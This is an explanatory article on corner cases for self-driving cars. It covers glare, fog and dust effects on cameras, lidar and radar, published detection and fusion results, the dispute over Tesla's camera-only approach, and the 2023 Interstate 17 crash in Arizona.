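# Self-driving cars in sun glare, fog and other rare conditions, and the problem of scarce data

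## What a corner case is, and how a learned driving system works

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car, and engineers now train much of that software on recorded driving instead of writing it by hand. Such a car might be heading west on a fast road shortly before sunset. The sun, just above the road, turns a large patch in the middle of the camera image white, and another car has stopped in the lane inside that patch. At 100 km/h the self-driving car covers about 28 metres every second, so it has to start braking while the stopped car is still a small shape in the white patch.

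The pixels that should show the stopped car carry almost no information. The training recordings also bias the software towards the answer "the lane is clear", because the road was presumably open in nearly every recording with low sun. Crashes roughly like this have happened. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that Tesla's camera-only Full Self-Driving (FSD) lost track of, or never detected, a vehicle ahead in several crashes in poor visibility.

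A corner case is a situation that is rare in the training data or unusually hard for the system, and in which a wrong action can be dangerous. The long tail is the many kinds of situations that are each rare but together make up much of the risk. Which situations are rare or hard depends on how the driving system works and what data it learned from.

### From sensors to steering

The classic design is a chain of stages that starts with sensors. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. According to the survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), cameras give rich detail for identifying objects but work poorly in glare and poor light. Lidar captures shape precisely in any light but works less well on reflective surfaces and at long range. Radar works well in bad weather but measures direction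 imprecisely and sometimes detects objects that aren't there.

Designers sometimes put numbers on these differences. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) rates each sensor from 0 to 1. For identifying objects, the camera gets 0.90 and radar 0.30, while for judging distance, the camera gets 0.45 and lidar 1.00. The paper stresses that these ratings are engineering assumptions; they were not measured on the road.

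Perception software turns the raw signals into a description of the surroundings, including cars, lane edges and free road. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues describe in *Space, Time, and Interaction* how the vehicle combines those predictions with the course of the road and the traffic rules. Planning chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake signals. In the architecture that *A Hierarchical Test Platform for Vision Language Model (VLM)-Integrated Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes, these signals go to the vehicle's drive-by-wire system.

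In the sunset example, perception misses the car. The later stages work correctly, but from wrong input. Prediction has no car to track, the planner treats the lane as free, and the controller holds a steady 100 km/h.

Planning can fail even when perception is perfect. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 2,201 work-zone scenes from dashcam videos and gave several planners the true positions of all objects to rule out sensor errors. The learned planners had trained on ordinary driving. Careful human driving scores above 90 in these scenes on the simulator's scale. The best purely learned planner scored 32.7, a hand-written rule-based planner 53.0, and a learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism 57.5. Many failures occurred because the planners did not change lanes when temporary cones required it.

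An end-to-end model merges the stages into one network that takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory. Its designers no longer have to decide in advance what perception should pass on to planning, so a faint cue, such as a brake light at the edge of the glare, can in principle influence braking directly. The model still cannot recover information that the sun wiped out of the image. Engineers also lose the intermediate list of objects, where they could have seen that the stopped car was missing, so many models keep some outputs of this kind.

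### Training data, supervision and the design domain

A network learns from recorded examples, called training data. For perception, each example pairs a sensor recording with a label, such as an outline around every car. For an end-to-end model, the label is usually the trajectory that a human driver took. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the average difference between its outputs and the labels across the whole collection. A mistake on one recording in a million barely changes that average, so a network can score very well without having learned anything about that recording.

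How much a mistake matters also depends on whether a human is supervising. The engineering body SAE has standardised the levels of driving automation. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human must supervise at all times. At Level 4, automated driving, the system drives without a supervising human within stated limits. Tesla labels FSD a partial driving automation system, as NHTSA noted when it opened its investigation. Tesla also put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that these vehicles lack a permanently attached steering wheel and brake pedal. If a driver-assistance system is blinded, the person behind the wheel may react in time, but a blinded Cybercab must rely on its own fallback.

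A system's stated limits are called its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and speeds for which it is designed to work. This domain can be very narrow. The Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler, which fall between assistance and full automation, operated only in traffic jams when Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann described them in 2025. Engineers often write the domain as a table, with one row for each feature, such as rain or road type, and the permitted values beside it.

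This does not exclude most corner cases. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, observe that many corner cases are absent from such a grid by definition, because nobody thought of them. They add that a grid can generate odd combinations of its entries but cannot express an event that unfolds over time. A car can also leave its domain just by turning a corner into low sun, and somebody or something then has to notice that it has. With driver assistance, that duty falls on the driver, and NHTSA suspected in an early letter to Tesla that FSD drivers may not know it.

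### The published definitions and levels

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte et al., 2019) gave an early formal definition, under which a corner case exists when a non-predictable relevant object is in a relevant location. The stopped car in the sun fits this definition well, but glare on its own does not, because glare is not an object. Bogdoll and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers data that are infrequent or represent a critical situation, and of which datasets contain few or no examples. *Detecting Corner Case in the Context of Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, 2022) removes the danger criterion and defines corner cases by scarcity alone. A team that counts its corner cases will get quite different totals under these three definitions.

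In 2020, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues sorted corner cases into levels, for cameras only, by how hard they should be to detect in theory. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) added a long list of worked examples, including a driver who turns into a westward street and faces the setting sun. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker and colleagues, 2021) extended the scheme to lidar and radar, and grouped the levels into a sensor layer (hardware and physical), a content layer (domain, object and scene) and a temporal layer (scenario). The examples below come from Breitenstein and colleagues and from the table of Heidecker's scheme reproduced in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022).

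| Level | What is unusual | Camera example | Lidar or radar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The sensor is faulty | Dead pixels | Broken lidar mirror |
| Physical | The sensor works, but the measurement is poor | Overexposure from the setting sun | Black cars that vanish from the lidar scan |
| Domain | The surroundings as a whole differ from the training data | European training data, American streets | Snow or rain in radar data |
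| Object | An unfamiliar thing | A bear on a residential street | A dust cloud in a lidar scan |
| Scene | Familiar things in an odd place or number | People on a billboard | A demonstration in radar data |
| Scenario | A sequence of events | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer | The same event over successive scans |

The same condition can belong to different levels for different sensors. Bright sun is a physical-level problem for a camera. A dust cloud is listed as an object-level problem for lidar, presumably because the laser pulses bounce off it and leave a cluster of points that looks solid. An engineer therefore can't tell which part of the system to repair from a crash report that lists only "dust".

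Heidecker's scheme also has a method layer, for cases in which a particular model reaches its limits because its training data were incomplete. A gap in one company's training set exists only for that company's model. The other levels describe the world as an expert sees it, including things that are unusual for everybody, such as a bear, but the expert may not know what the model has learned.

### Corner cases as gaps in the training data

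Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) start from that gap in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. They object that the levels are based on an expert's list of odd situations and ignore what the dataset contains. Their best example is the rush-hour traffic jam, which is a scene-level anomaly in the older scheme even though the Level 3 systems just mentioned worked only in traffic jams.

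Their own definition uses probability. Write x for what the sensor records and y for the correct label, and let P be the distribution of such pairs in the training data. A new pair is a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0, that is, if the training data contain practically nothing like it. Two main types follow:

- In a semantic corner case the label is new: P(y) ≈ 0. The image as a whole looks familiar, but some region of it shows an unfamiliar thing, such as a bear on an ordinary street.
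- In a covariate corner case the whole image is new, P(x) ≈ 0, while everything in it has a familiar label, P(y) > 0. Fog over a normal street is one if all the training images are clear.

Pixel-level and domain-level corner cases correspond to the covariate type, and object-level cases to the semantic type. Scene-level cases depend on the model. A tree lying in the road is like an unknown object to a network that has learned where trees belong, but it is not a corner case for one that ignores location. Scenario-level cases only partly fit the two types. When a child is hidden behind a parked van, for example, no single image reveals that the child is there. Schmidt and colleagues exclude such "observability" cases, which they treat as a matter for temporal context and cautious behaviour.

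It follows that a situation can stop being a corner case for a model, as fog does once a team adds enough foggy images to the training set. This is the definition's most useful feature for someone planning data collection, but it is a strange one for a regulator, since the same stretch of foggy road can then be a corner case for one manufacturer and not for another.

The definition also requires an estimate of P, which is difficult in practice. No new photograph exactly matches an earlier one, so a literal reading would make every image a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues therefore compare images by the average activations inside a trained network and measure how densely the training images cluster around the new one. They trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes without bad weather, and tested how well the method separated familiar images from shifted ones. It scored 99.9 on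 a set of real images with fog, rain, snow and night, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Simulated fog was harder to detect. The detector scored 98.5 in the thickest of three fogs and 67.8 in the thinnest. It mainly missed thin fog, which is somewhat reassuring because thin fog did little harm. One network's accuracy at labelling the scene was 75.8 per cent in the thinnest fog and 68.5 per cent in the thickest.

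In their test closest to glare, they pasted white boxes into images, and the method did not reliably detect boxes smaller than about 0.7 per cent of the picture. A car 100 metres ahead fills well under 0.1 per cent of a typical forward view. White boxes are a crude stand-in for the sun, but a patch of glare large enough to hide the car could go undetected.

They also tested combinations by adding simulated fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road. The effect of the fog depended on the model. With its threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels, a network called U3HS wrongly flagged 26.1 per cent of normal pixels in clear weather and 45.4 per cent in the thinnest fog. For a second network, Prior2Former, the figure stayed between 15 and 18 per cent throughout.

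### Rare, difficult, dangerous, unknown

Much of the confusion around corner cases comes from using "rare", "difficult", "dangerous" and "unknown" as synonyms. Rarity depends on how often a situation occurs on the road or in the data, difficulty on the given system and its sensors, and danger on what happens after a wrong action. A situation is unknown if the training data do not cover it, however often it occurs on the road. Breitenstein and colleagues distinguish whether a scenario is unknown from whether it is dangerous. In their examples, overtaking a cyclist is known and risky, an open railway crossing may be unknown and harmless, and a person stepping out from behind a trailer is both unknown and dangerous.

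Danger is the hardest property to judge from appearance. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, point out that a car must stop for a vehicle that blocks the lane, yield to the same vehicle when it occupies an intersection, and steer carefully around it when there is room beside it. They edited 21 kinds of hazard into 850 real driving scenes, wherever one suited the scene, and tested seven planners on the 3,181 edited versions that passed a quality review. Depending on the planner, the planned paths entered the hazard zone in 78 to 92 per cent of these versions. The planners could not correct their paths as they drew closer, so these figures do not predict crash rates, but they do suggest that good results on routine scenes carry over poorly to hazardous ones.

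Four situations show how the definitions divide.

Ordinary glare over an open road is common both in the world and in a large fleet's recordings, so it is not a corner case on the density account. The older scheme still lists it as one, at the physical level. It also meets the working definition given at the start, because of its difficulty rather than its rarity. Driving on at full speed without being able to see is a dangerous action even if the road turns out to be empty.

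A stopped car in glare fits none of the levels well, because they sort cases by one kind of oddity at a time. It also fits neither of Schmidt's two types, semantic and covariate. The image looks like the many glare images in the training set, so P(x) is not small, and "car" is among the most frequent labels, so P(y) is not small either. But the training set lacks that image together with that label, so the general definition, P(x, y) ≈ 0, does cover this case. A detector that looks for strange images or strange objects could miss it.

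A truck hauling a tree is close to the opposite case. In clear daylight every sensor gets a good view of it, and trucks and trees are both familiar, but the arrangement is new. The older scheme calls this a scene-level case. Problems arise if the system classifies the tree as roadside vegetation, or measures its following distance to the truck's tailgate when the branches extend two metres further back. A planner that keeps clear of anything solid can avoid the tree without identifying it.

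Whether a plastic bag on the road is a corner case depends on how the particular car responds to it, so the image alone isn't enough to decide. Bags are common litter, though labelled examples may be few, and driving over one is usually harmless. The danger arises if the car brakes hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind, or if a system that has learned to ignore bags mistakes a pale rock for one.

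Of the four, the stopped car in the sun deserves the most attention. In a letter to Tesla that Electrek (2026) dates to 2 July, NHTSA called glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common during vehicle operation". Cars that stop in a lane are not unusual either, but the combination is often rare. Suppose that low sun blinds the camera in one minute of driving out of a hundred, and that a stationary car blocks the lane in one minute out of a thousand. If the two were independent, they would coincide in one minute out of a hundred thousand. They probably aren't independent, because human drivers blinded by the sun also brake late and crash, leaving their cars stopped in the lane where glare most impairs the next car's camera.

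## What glare, fog and dust do to cameras, lidar and radar

Low sun degrades a camera image in several separate ways, and an engineer can fix one without fixing the others. Fog and dust hang in the air between the car and the object, so they affect lidar as well as cameras.

### How glare hides a car

Each pixel in a camera sensor collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it during the exposure, up to a limit. Once a pixel reaches that limit, or saturates, extra light no longer changes its value. Two surfaces bright enough to saturate their pixels appear as the same white, and software can't recover the difference between them because the sensor never recorded it.

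How soon this happens depends on the sensor's dynamic range, which is the ratio between the brightest light it can record without saturating (Lmax) and the dimmest light it can separate from its own noise (Lmin). Engineers state the ratio in decibels:

dynamic range = 20 · log₁₀(Lmax / Lmin)

According to *ISETHDR* (2024), which presents a simulated dataset of driving scenes, headlamps and street lights at night can be 100,000 times brighter than the dark areas near them. Every factor of ten adds 20 dB, so this is a dynamic range of 100 dB, more than most sensors can capture in one exposure. A sensor that stores 12-bit values in proportion to the light covers at most about 72 dB. The driving dataset ROD, which *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) uses for its experiments, contains 24-bit values from a Sony IMX490 sensor. In theory, 24 bits span about 144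 dB, but noise and stray light keep the usable range lower.

Cameras respond to a bright scene by shortening the exposure, which preserves detail in part of the sky but darkens everything else. Suppose the shaded rear of a stopped car has a pixel value of 160 and the shadow under the car has a value of 80. If the camera cuts the exposure to a sixteenth, the values become 10 and 5, and a few units of sensor noise can hide the difference between the car and its shadow.

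When a car is between the camera and the setting sun, its rear is in shade and would not saturate a pixel by itself. Much of the light that covers it in the image is flare, which comes from elsewhere in the scene. *ISETHDR* attributes this flare to the shape of the aperture, scratches and dust, and reflections between the lens elements, and notes that it can hide a pedestrian in front of a bright light. A dirty windscreen scatters even more light.

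Scattered light adds roughly the same brightness to neighbouring pixels, which lowers contrast. If a road surface has a brightness of 100 and a car has a brightness of 20, the car is 80 per cent darker than the road. If scattered sunlight adds 400 to both, the values become 500 and 420, and the car is only 16 per cent darker.

Glare can also come from the road. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), which tests lane detection on synthetic images, describes how sunlight reflected off the road hides lane markings, especially white and dashed ones. A wet road can hide the markings completely.

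### What better sensors and raw data can repair

High-dynamic-range cameras are designed to reduce saturation. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) explains that the older method combines three pictures taken at different shutter speeds. Anything that moves between the pictures leaves a staggered blur, and the extra exposures reduce frame rate or resolution. Newer sensors capture a wide range of brightness in a single shot, which avoids most of that blur, but they still saturate in bright enough light.

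Detail can also be lost after the sensor records it, because an image signal processor normally compresses the brightness range and adjusts the colours to make a picture for human eyes. The raw values from before this step are proportional to the incoming light and keep detail in areas close to saturation, as *ILLRAW* (2026) notes.

Raw data also have drawbacks. Most raw values fall within a small part of the available range, and *ILLRAW* notes that spreading them out with ordinary tone mapping helps a detector. *RAWild* (2026) notes that detectors trained on raw data from one sensor are prone to losing accuracy when the sensor changes. A manufacturer that replaces its cameras between vehicle generations would face this problem.

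Scattered light is the hardest part to remove. Some methods estimate how light from a bright point spreads over the image and then calculate what the image would look like without it. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that even high-dynamic-range cameras often cannot capture the full range of a scene, which limits such methods. Noise is a further limit, because software can subtract the average brightness of the veil but not its random fluctuations. Light arrives as individual photons, and a count of N photons fluctuates by about √N. If the brightness values in the example above are photon counts, the difference of 80 between road and car is eight times the fluctuation in the road pixel without the veil. With a veil of 400 it is less than four times the fluctuation, and with a veil of 10,000 the fluctuation is about 100, which is larger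 than the difference.

| What goes wrong | High-dynamic-range sensor | Raw sensor values |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels saturate | Helps, up to the sensor's own limit | No help |
| A short exposure darkens the rest | Largely avoids it | Keep faint detail, but not detail below the noise |
| The image processor discards detail | Little help if the processor compresses the result again | Avoid it |
| Scattered light lowers contrast | Keeps the veiled area from saturating | Make subtraction easier, but the noise stays |

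The remaining remedies act on light before it reaches the sensor. They include anti-reflective lens coatings, a clean windscreen and a shade. A laboratory system in *A DMD-Based Adaptive Modulation Method for High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) uses an array of tiny mirrors in front of the sensor to dim only the bright regions, and reaches a dynamic range above 120 dB. It is designed to measure strain in materials, and the paper leaves real-time operation and a portable version to future work.

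Tesla has claimed much more for raw data. According to NHTSA, the company said in an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough it called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The Tesla news site Teslarati quotes chief executive Elon Musk as explaining that the sensor's data are sound but the image processor washes them out, so Tesla bypasses the processor. He is describing the use of raw values, which does not require a sensor that literally counts single photons, though such sensors exist.

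The mechanism could plausibly recover detail that the image processor had discarded, but it would not recover a saturated pixel or remove the noise of scattered light, so "eliminates" overstates what it can do. Public evidence is limited. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) repeats the claim with a pair of comparison images, which do not show how often the system detects a car in glare. When NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or on which vehicles. Tesla has asked the agency to keep its photon-counting data from low-visibility situations confidential, and no independent test appears to have been published.

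### How fog removes contrast

Fog consists of water droplets that scatter light out of its path. Some of the light from an object never reaches the camera, and light from the sky and from headlamps scatters into the camera instead. The standard model combines both effects for each pixel:

I = J · t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

I is the brightness the camera records, and J is the brightness it would record in clear air. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, d is the distance to the object in metres, and β is the extinction coefficient, which increases with the density of the fog.

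If two surfaces at the same distance have clear-air brightness J₁ and J₂, the term A(1 − t) is the same for both and cancels, so their recorded brightness differs by (J₁ − J₂) · t. Since t falls exponentially with distance, so does contrast. The visibility distance V is where 5 per cent of the contrast remains, so exp(−βV) = 0.05 and V = ln(20)/β, or about 3/β.

With β = 0.03 per metre, V is 100 metres. About 22 per cent of the contrast is left at 50 metres, where t is exp(−1.5), and 5 per cent at 100 metres, where t is exp(−3). If a dark car has a brightness of 20 in clear air and the fog has a brightness of 200, the camera records the car at about 160 from 50 metres away, which is 40 below the fog around it. From 100 metres it records 191, only 9 below. A good sensor can still measure a difference of 9, so the car is faintly present in the data, whereas it would be lost in a saturated part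 of the image.

Low sun makes fog worse for cameras. Droplets scatter much of the sunlight forwards, so A is largest in the direction of the sun, and the bright haze can cause the saturation and short exposures described above.

*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) applied this model to about 133,000 simulated driving frames, so that every scene exists in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. A camera detector trained only on clear images scored 0.692 in clear air and 0.561, 0.459 and 0.272 in the three fogs, where 1 is perfect. After training on fog of the matching density, it scored 0.693, 0.716 and 0.647. Most of the loss therefore came from the detector's unfamiliarity with foggy images, which still contained enough information for it to use. However, the fog model doesn't include sensor noise, so faint cars are probably easier to detect in these images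 than they would be on the road.

### Why lidar suffers twice

A lidar emits a laser pulse, measures the time Δt until the reflection returns, and calculates the distance as R = cΔt/2, where c is the speed of light. The light crosses the fog twice, so the fraction that survives is exp(−2βR). In the same fog with 100 metres of visibility, about 5 per cent of the light survives the round trip to an object 50 metres away, and 0.25 per cent survives the round trip to one 100 metres away.

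These fractions come on top of the losses in clear air, where the return weakens with the square of the distance. The object at 100 metres therefore reflects a quarter as much back to the sensor as it would at 50, and with the fog included, its return is about 80 times weaker. Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, add that wet surfaces reflect less than dry ones and that eye-safety rules prevent manufacturers from simply raising the laser power. Changing the laser's wavelength helps little in thick fog. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) cites laboratory work in which attenuation did not depend on wavelength between 600 and 1,500 nanometres once visibility fell below 500 metres.

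Fog droplets weaken the returns from objects and also reflect some of the pulse straight back to the sensor, which is called backscatter. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) models the fog as a "soft target" spread along the beam and the object as a "hard target" at its end. The sensor receives the sum of the two reflections. Fog close to the car reflects strongly because the light travels only a few metres, and in dense fog this peak can exceed the reflection from a solid object 30 metres away. A lidar that reports the strongest return then places a point in the empty air near the car and misses the object.

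These false points cluster where the beam meets no solid object nearby. Hahner and colleagues show a real foggy scene with many false points on the side of the road that has open space behind the guard rail, and none on the side where a hill rises beside the road. The open lane ahead also has nothing nearby to reflect the beam, and it is where the car most needs to see. Many lidars can report the last return of each pulse instead of the strongest, which reduces the false points but still leaves a significant number.

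Fog chambers let researchers vary the density of fog while keeping everything else fixed. Li and colleagues placed boards of known reflectivity, a car, a dummy and traffic signs between 5 and 27 metres from a common type of rotating lidar. They filled the chamber with fog until visibility was 10 metres, then recorded as the fog thinned. The lidar's distance errors grew with fog density and target distance, and were larger for dark surfaces than for bright ones.

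*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) reports that pulsed lidar reached no further than about 25 metres when visibility was below 50 metres. By the equation above, 5 per cent of the light remains after a round trip to 25 metres at 50 metres of visibility. As a rough rule, the range of a lidar of that generation in dense fog was about half the visibility distance.

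### Dust and spray

In the fog model, β is the same everywhere between the car and the object. That is reasonable for a fog bank but wrong for a dust plume behind a truck or the spray from its tyres. The general formula replaces βd with the sum of the extinction along the path. A plume 10 metres deep with β = 0.3 per metre gives a sum of 3, so it removes as much contrast as 100 metres of fog with β = 0.03. The air before and behind the plume can be clear, so it will not show up in a weather report or an average visibility reading.

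A dust plume has an edge, which fog usually lacks. This edge produces a cluster of lidar points that looks solid, and the car may brake for it. The dust may also hide a car behind it. Dust grains absorb some light and scatter some, so dust can look brown and dark against the sky or dazzling white with the sun behind it.

Spray drops are far larger than fog droplets, move with the vehicle that throws them up, and change within a fraction of a second. Both spray and dust also settle on lenses, sensor covers and the windscreen, where they keep interfering with the sensors after the cloud has gone. Measurements of spray and dust are scarce, as most of the detailed testing concerns fog. Li and colleagues cite one older field comparison in which a radar proved more robust than two lidars in rain, mist and dust.

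### Why radar gets through, and what it misses

Automotive radar works at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of roughly 4 millimetres. Fog droplets measure between 1 and 40 micrometres, so even the largest are about a hundred times smaller than the radar's wavelength and hardly scatter its signal. Ordinary lidar has a wavelength of 0.9 micrometres, close to the size of the smaller droplets, so fog scatters its light strongly. Glare doesn't affect radar, because radar supplies its own signal in a band where the sun is faint.

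Radar's wavelength is so long that an antenna small enough to fit behind a bumper can't focus it finely. The radar that Bijelic and colleagues mounted on their test car had an angular resolution of 1 degree, which at 100 metres is a strip about 1.7 metres wide, roughly the width of a car. One pixel of their camera covered less than 4 centimetres at that distance. The radar could detect something 100 metres ahead without reliably showing whether it was in the lane or beside it.

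Radar also has difficulty with stationary objects. It measures how quickly each reflecting object approaches, so a moving car stands out from its surroundings by its speed. A stopped car approaches at the same speed as the guard rail, the sign gantry and the metal plate in the road, so the system has to separate them by direction, which is what radar measures worst. Older driver-assistance systems often suppressed stationary returns at high speed to keep the car from braking for bridges. Newer "4D" radars also measure height, which helps distinguish bridges from obstacles on the road.

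In the sunset example, the glare does not affect the radar, but the stopped car is the kind of object radar is most likely to discard.

The 2025 review *All You Need for Object Detection* rates cameras and lidar "poor" and radar "very good" in adverse weather. Such ratings group glare with fog and don't measure how much combining sensors helps.

### What measured comparisons found

Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland with cameras, lidar, radar and a gated camera. A gated camera lights the scene with laser flashes and opens its shutter only when light returns from a chosen distance. They trained car detectors only on clear-weather data and tested them on data from real fog. The scores below are average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines how many real cars a detector finds with how many false ones it reports. They cover cars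 rated moderately difficult to detect, and dense fog means visibility below 100 metres.

| Sensors | Clear weather | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| Lidar alone | 57.3 | 25.2 |
| Radar alone | 8.5 | 13.6 |
| All sensors, simple fusion | 78.0 | 68.5 |
| All sensors, adaptive fusion | 85.6 | 81.5 |

Lidar lost more than half of its score, as the physics predicts. The camera's apparent improvement may reflect easier scenes rather than a benefit from fog. Bijelic and colleagues warn that the scenes differ between weather conditions, and that scores rise when there is less traffic and fewer cars hide one another. In *FogDrive*, which compares identical scenes with and without fog, the untrained camera detector lost between 19 and 61 per cent of its score. The radar's very low figures may partly reflect the test, because the task was to draw boxes in the camera image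 and the radar supplied at most 100 points, without height.

Simply fusing the sensors' data gave worse results in dense fog than using the camera alone. The network had learned to rely on the agreement between lidar and camera data in clear weather, but in fog the two no longer agreed. The adaptive version used entropy to measure how much information each region of each sensor's data contained, and gave less weight to regions with little. Its training data included no fog, yet it outperformed each sensor used alone.

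*RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) tested the same idea on better radar, using K-Radar, a set of real drives recorded with camera, lidar and 4D radar in seven kinds of weather. It scored how accurately each detector located cars on a map of the road. In fog, a camera–radar network scored 66.3, and adding lidar raised its score to 87.1. A different network that used only lidar and radar scored 89.7, which rose to 93.9 when Park and colleagues added a camera with their own fusion method.

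The two studies tested different tasks, which may explain why lidar was so valuable in fog here despite the earlier result. A detector can draw a box around a car in an image without knowing its distance, but it needs the distance to place the car on a map. Lidar measures that distance directly, while a camera must infer it. The K-Radar networks had also trained on bad weather. The fog in these recordings was not necessarily thick, since the lidar–radar network scored higher in fog than in normal weather. As in the older study, it is therefore safer to compare sensors in the same weather than to compare results across weather conditions.

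Park and colleagues then sorted the recordings by how much of the camera image snow, rain or fog had covered. With the image entirely covered, the lidar–radar network scored 59.0, and adding the camera in the ordinary way reduced this to 55.6. A second network dropped further, from 38.8 to 25.4, when the team trained all parts together. Their method estimates a reliability between 0 and 1 for every part of the image and reduces the camera's contribution where reliability is low. This raised the two scores to 59.0 and 38.4. When part of the image remained visible, both networks scored higher with the method than without a camera.

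The system needs explicit training to judge that reliability. When Park and colleagues trained the first network to set the weights using detection errors alone, the overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4. With examples labelled as clean or covered, plus a correction for slight misalignment between the sensors, the score rose to 82.0.

*FogDrive* reports a smaller benefit from radar. When Panwar and colleagues added simulated radar to a camera–lidar detector, its score rose by only about 0.01 at each of the three fog densities, and least in the densest fog. This probably understates what radar can do, because their radar faced forwards and covered fewer than half of the labelled cars, and the simulator did not model how strongly different objects reflect radar.

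### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and has relied on cameras since. Musk argues that cameras and a neural network should be enough because people drive with eyes and a brain. He also argues that additional sensors can do harm, and *tesla all in for computer vision* quotes him asking at the time, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a related remark, that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier.

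The argument from human sight shows only that vision can support driving as well as people drive, and people crash in glare and fog too. A driver can also lower the visor, move their head and slow down, while a camera is fixed in place and limited to its sensor's dynamic range. The fog measurements give the argument some support. In the test by Bijelic and colleagues, adaptive fusion beat the camera alone by about 10 points in clear weather but only about 3 in dense fog, and the camera detector in *FogDrive* regained most of its performance with suitable training. However, both tests scored boxes in an image, and a car that has to brake also needs the distance. For distance, the K-Radar results favour lidar, although that study did not include a camera-only detector for comparison.

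Musk's worry about conflicting sensors has a basis. Simple fusion in dense fog scored about 10 points below the camera alone, and a blinded camera similarly worsened the results of a lidar–radar system. But both teams largely removed the harm by weighting each sensor according to its condition. The answer to "which one do you believe?" is the radar in glare and usually the camera on a clear day. A disagreement can also reveal that a sensor has failed, which a car with only cameras has fewer ways to detect.

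Musk may have held a more qualified view. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays Electrek, reports that he conceded privately that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available. It also reports that NHTSA has demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

Supporters of mixed sensors rightly argue that a system is safer if its parts fail in different conditions, but they often overstate how different the conditions are. Jalopnik, for example, writes that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar, which is true of radar in fog but not of lidar. Dense fog degrades both cameras and lidar, so a car with both can't count them as independent safeguards. Radar still works in dense fog, but it gives the least detailed picture of the three.

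Low sun should barely affect lidar, because lidar provides its own light and a narrow filter in front of its detector blocks most of the sun's. Lidar also measures shape well enough to tell a stopped car from a guard rail, which older radar struggles to do. On physical grounds, lidar is therefore the most useful addition for detecting a stopped car in sun glare, and radar is the most useful for detecting one in fog. Measurements support the choice of radar in fog, but there is much less evidence for lidar in glare, because neither the K-Radar comparison nor the one by Bijelic and colleagues has a separate category for low sun.

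## Reported crashes in glare, fog and dust

Sensor comparisons have hardly covered low sun, but police and federal investigators have examined real crashes in it. The best documented involved a Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving (FSD) in Arizona in November 2023. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after that crash and three similar ones, and by March 2026 it was examining nine crashes.

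### The crash on Interstate 17

The crash happened near Rimrock, about 100 miles north of Phoenix, just after 5 p.m. CBS News' *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system faces probe after pedestrian death* reports the Arizona Department of Public Safety's account. An earlier collision between two vehicles had blocked the freeway's left lane. Johna Story, who was 71, and one other person had stepped out of a Toyota 4Runner to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y struck Story and the 4Runner, and she died at the scene. The department's spokesman said police did not charge the Tesla's driver because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. He said glare had also contributed to the first collision.

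The sun therefore helped create the obstacle and hide it, so a risk estimate can't treat glare and blocked lanes as independent.

The Arizona police give the date as 27 November, but NHTSA gives it as 28 November. Time zones may explain the difference, because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Coordinated Universal Time. NHTSA has not commented on the discrepancy.

Bloomberg later obtained video from the Tesla. According to Carscoops, direct sunlight on the horizon made the road ahead impossible to see, but there were signs of trouble. A car in the right lane slowed down, vehicles stood on the right shoulder, and a bystander waved for traffic to slow. The Tesla veered left, then back towards the road, and struck the parked 4Runner and Story. The driver wrote in a statement to police that cars had stopped in front of him and "by the time I saw them, I had no place to go".

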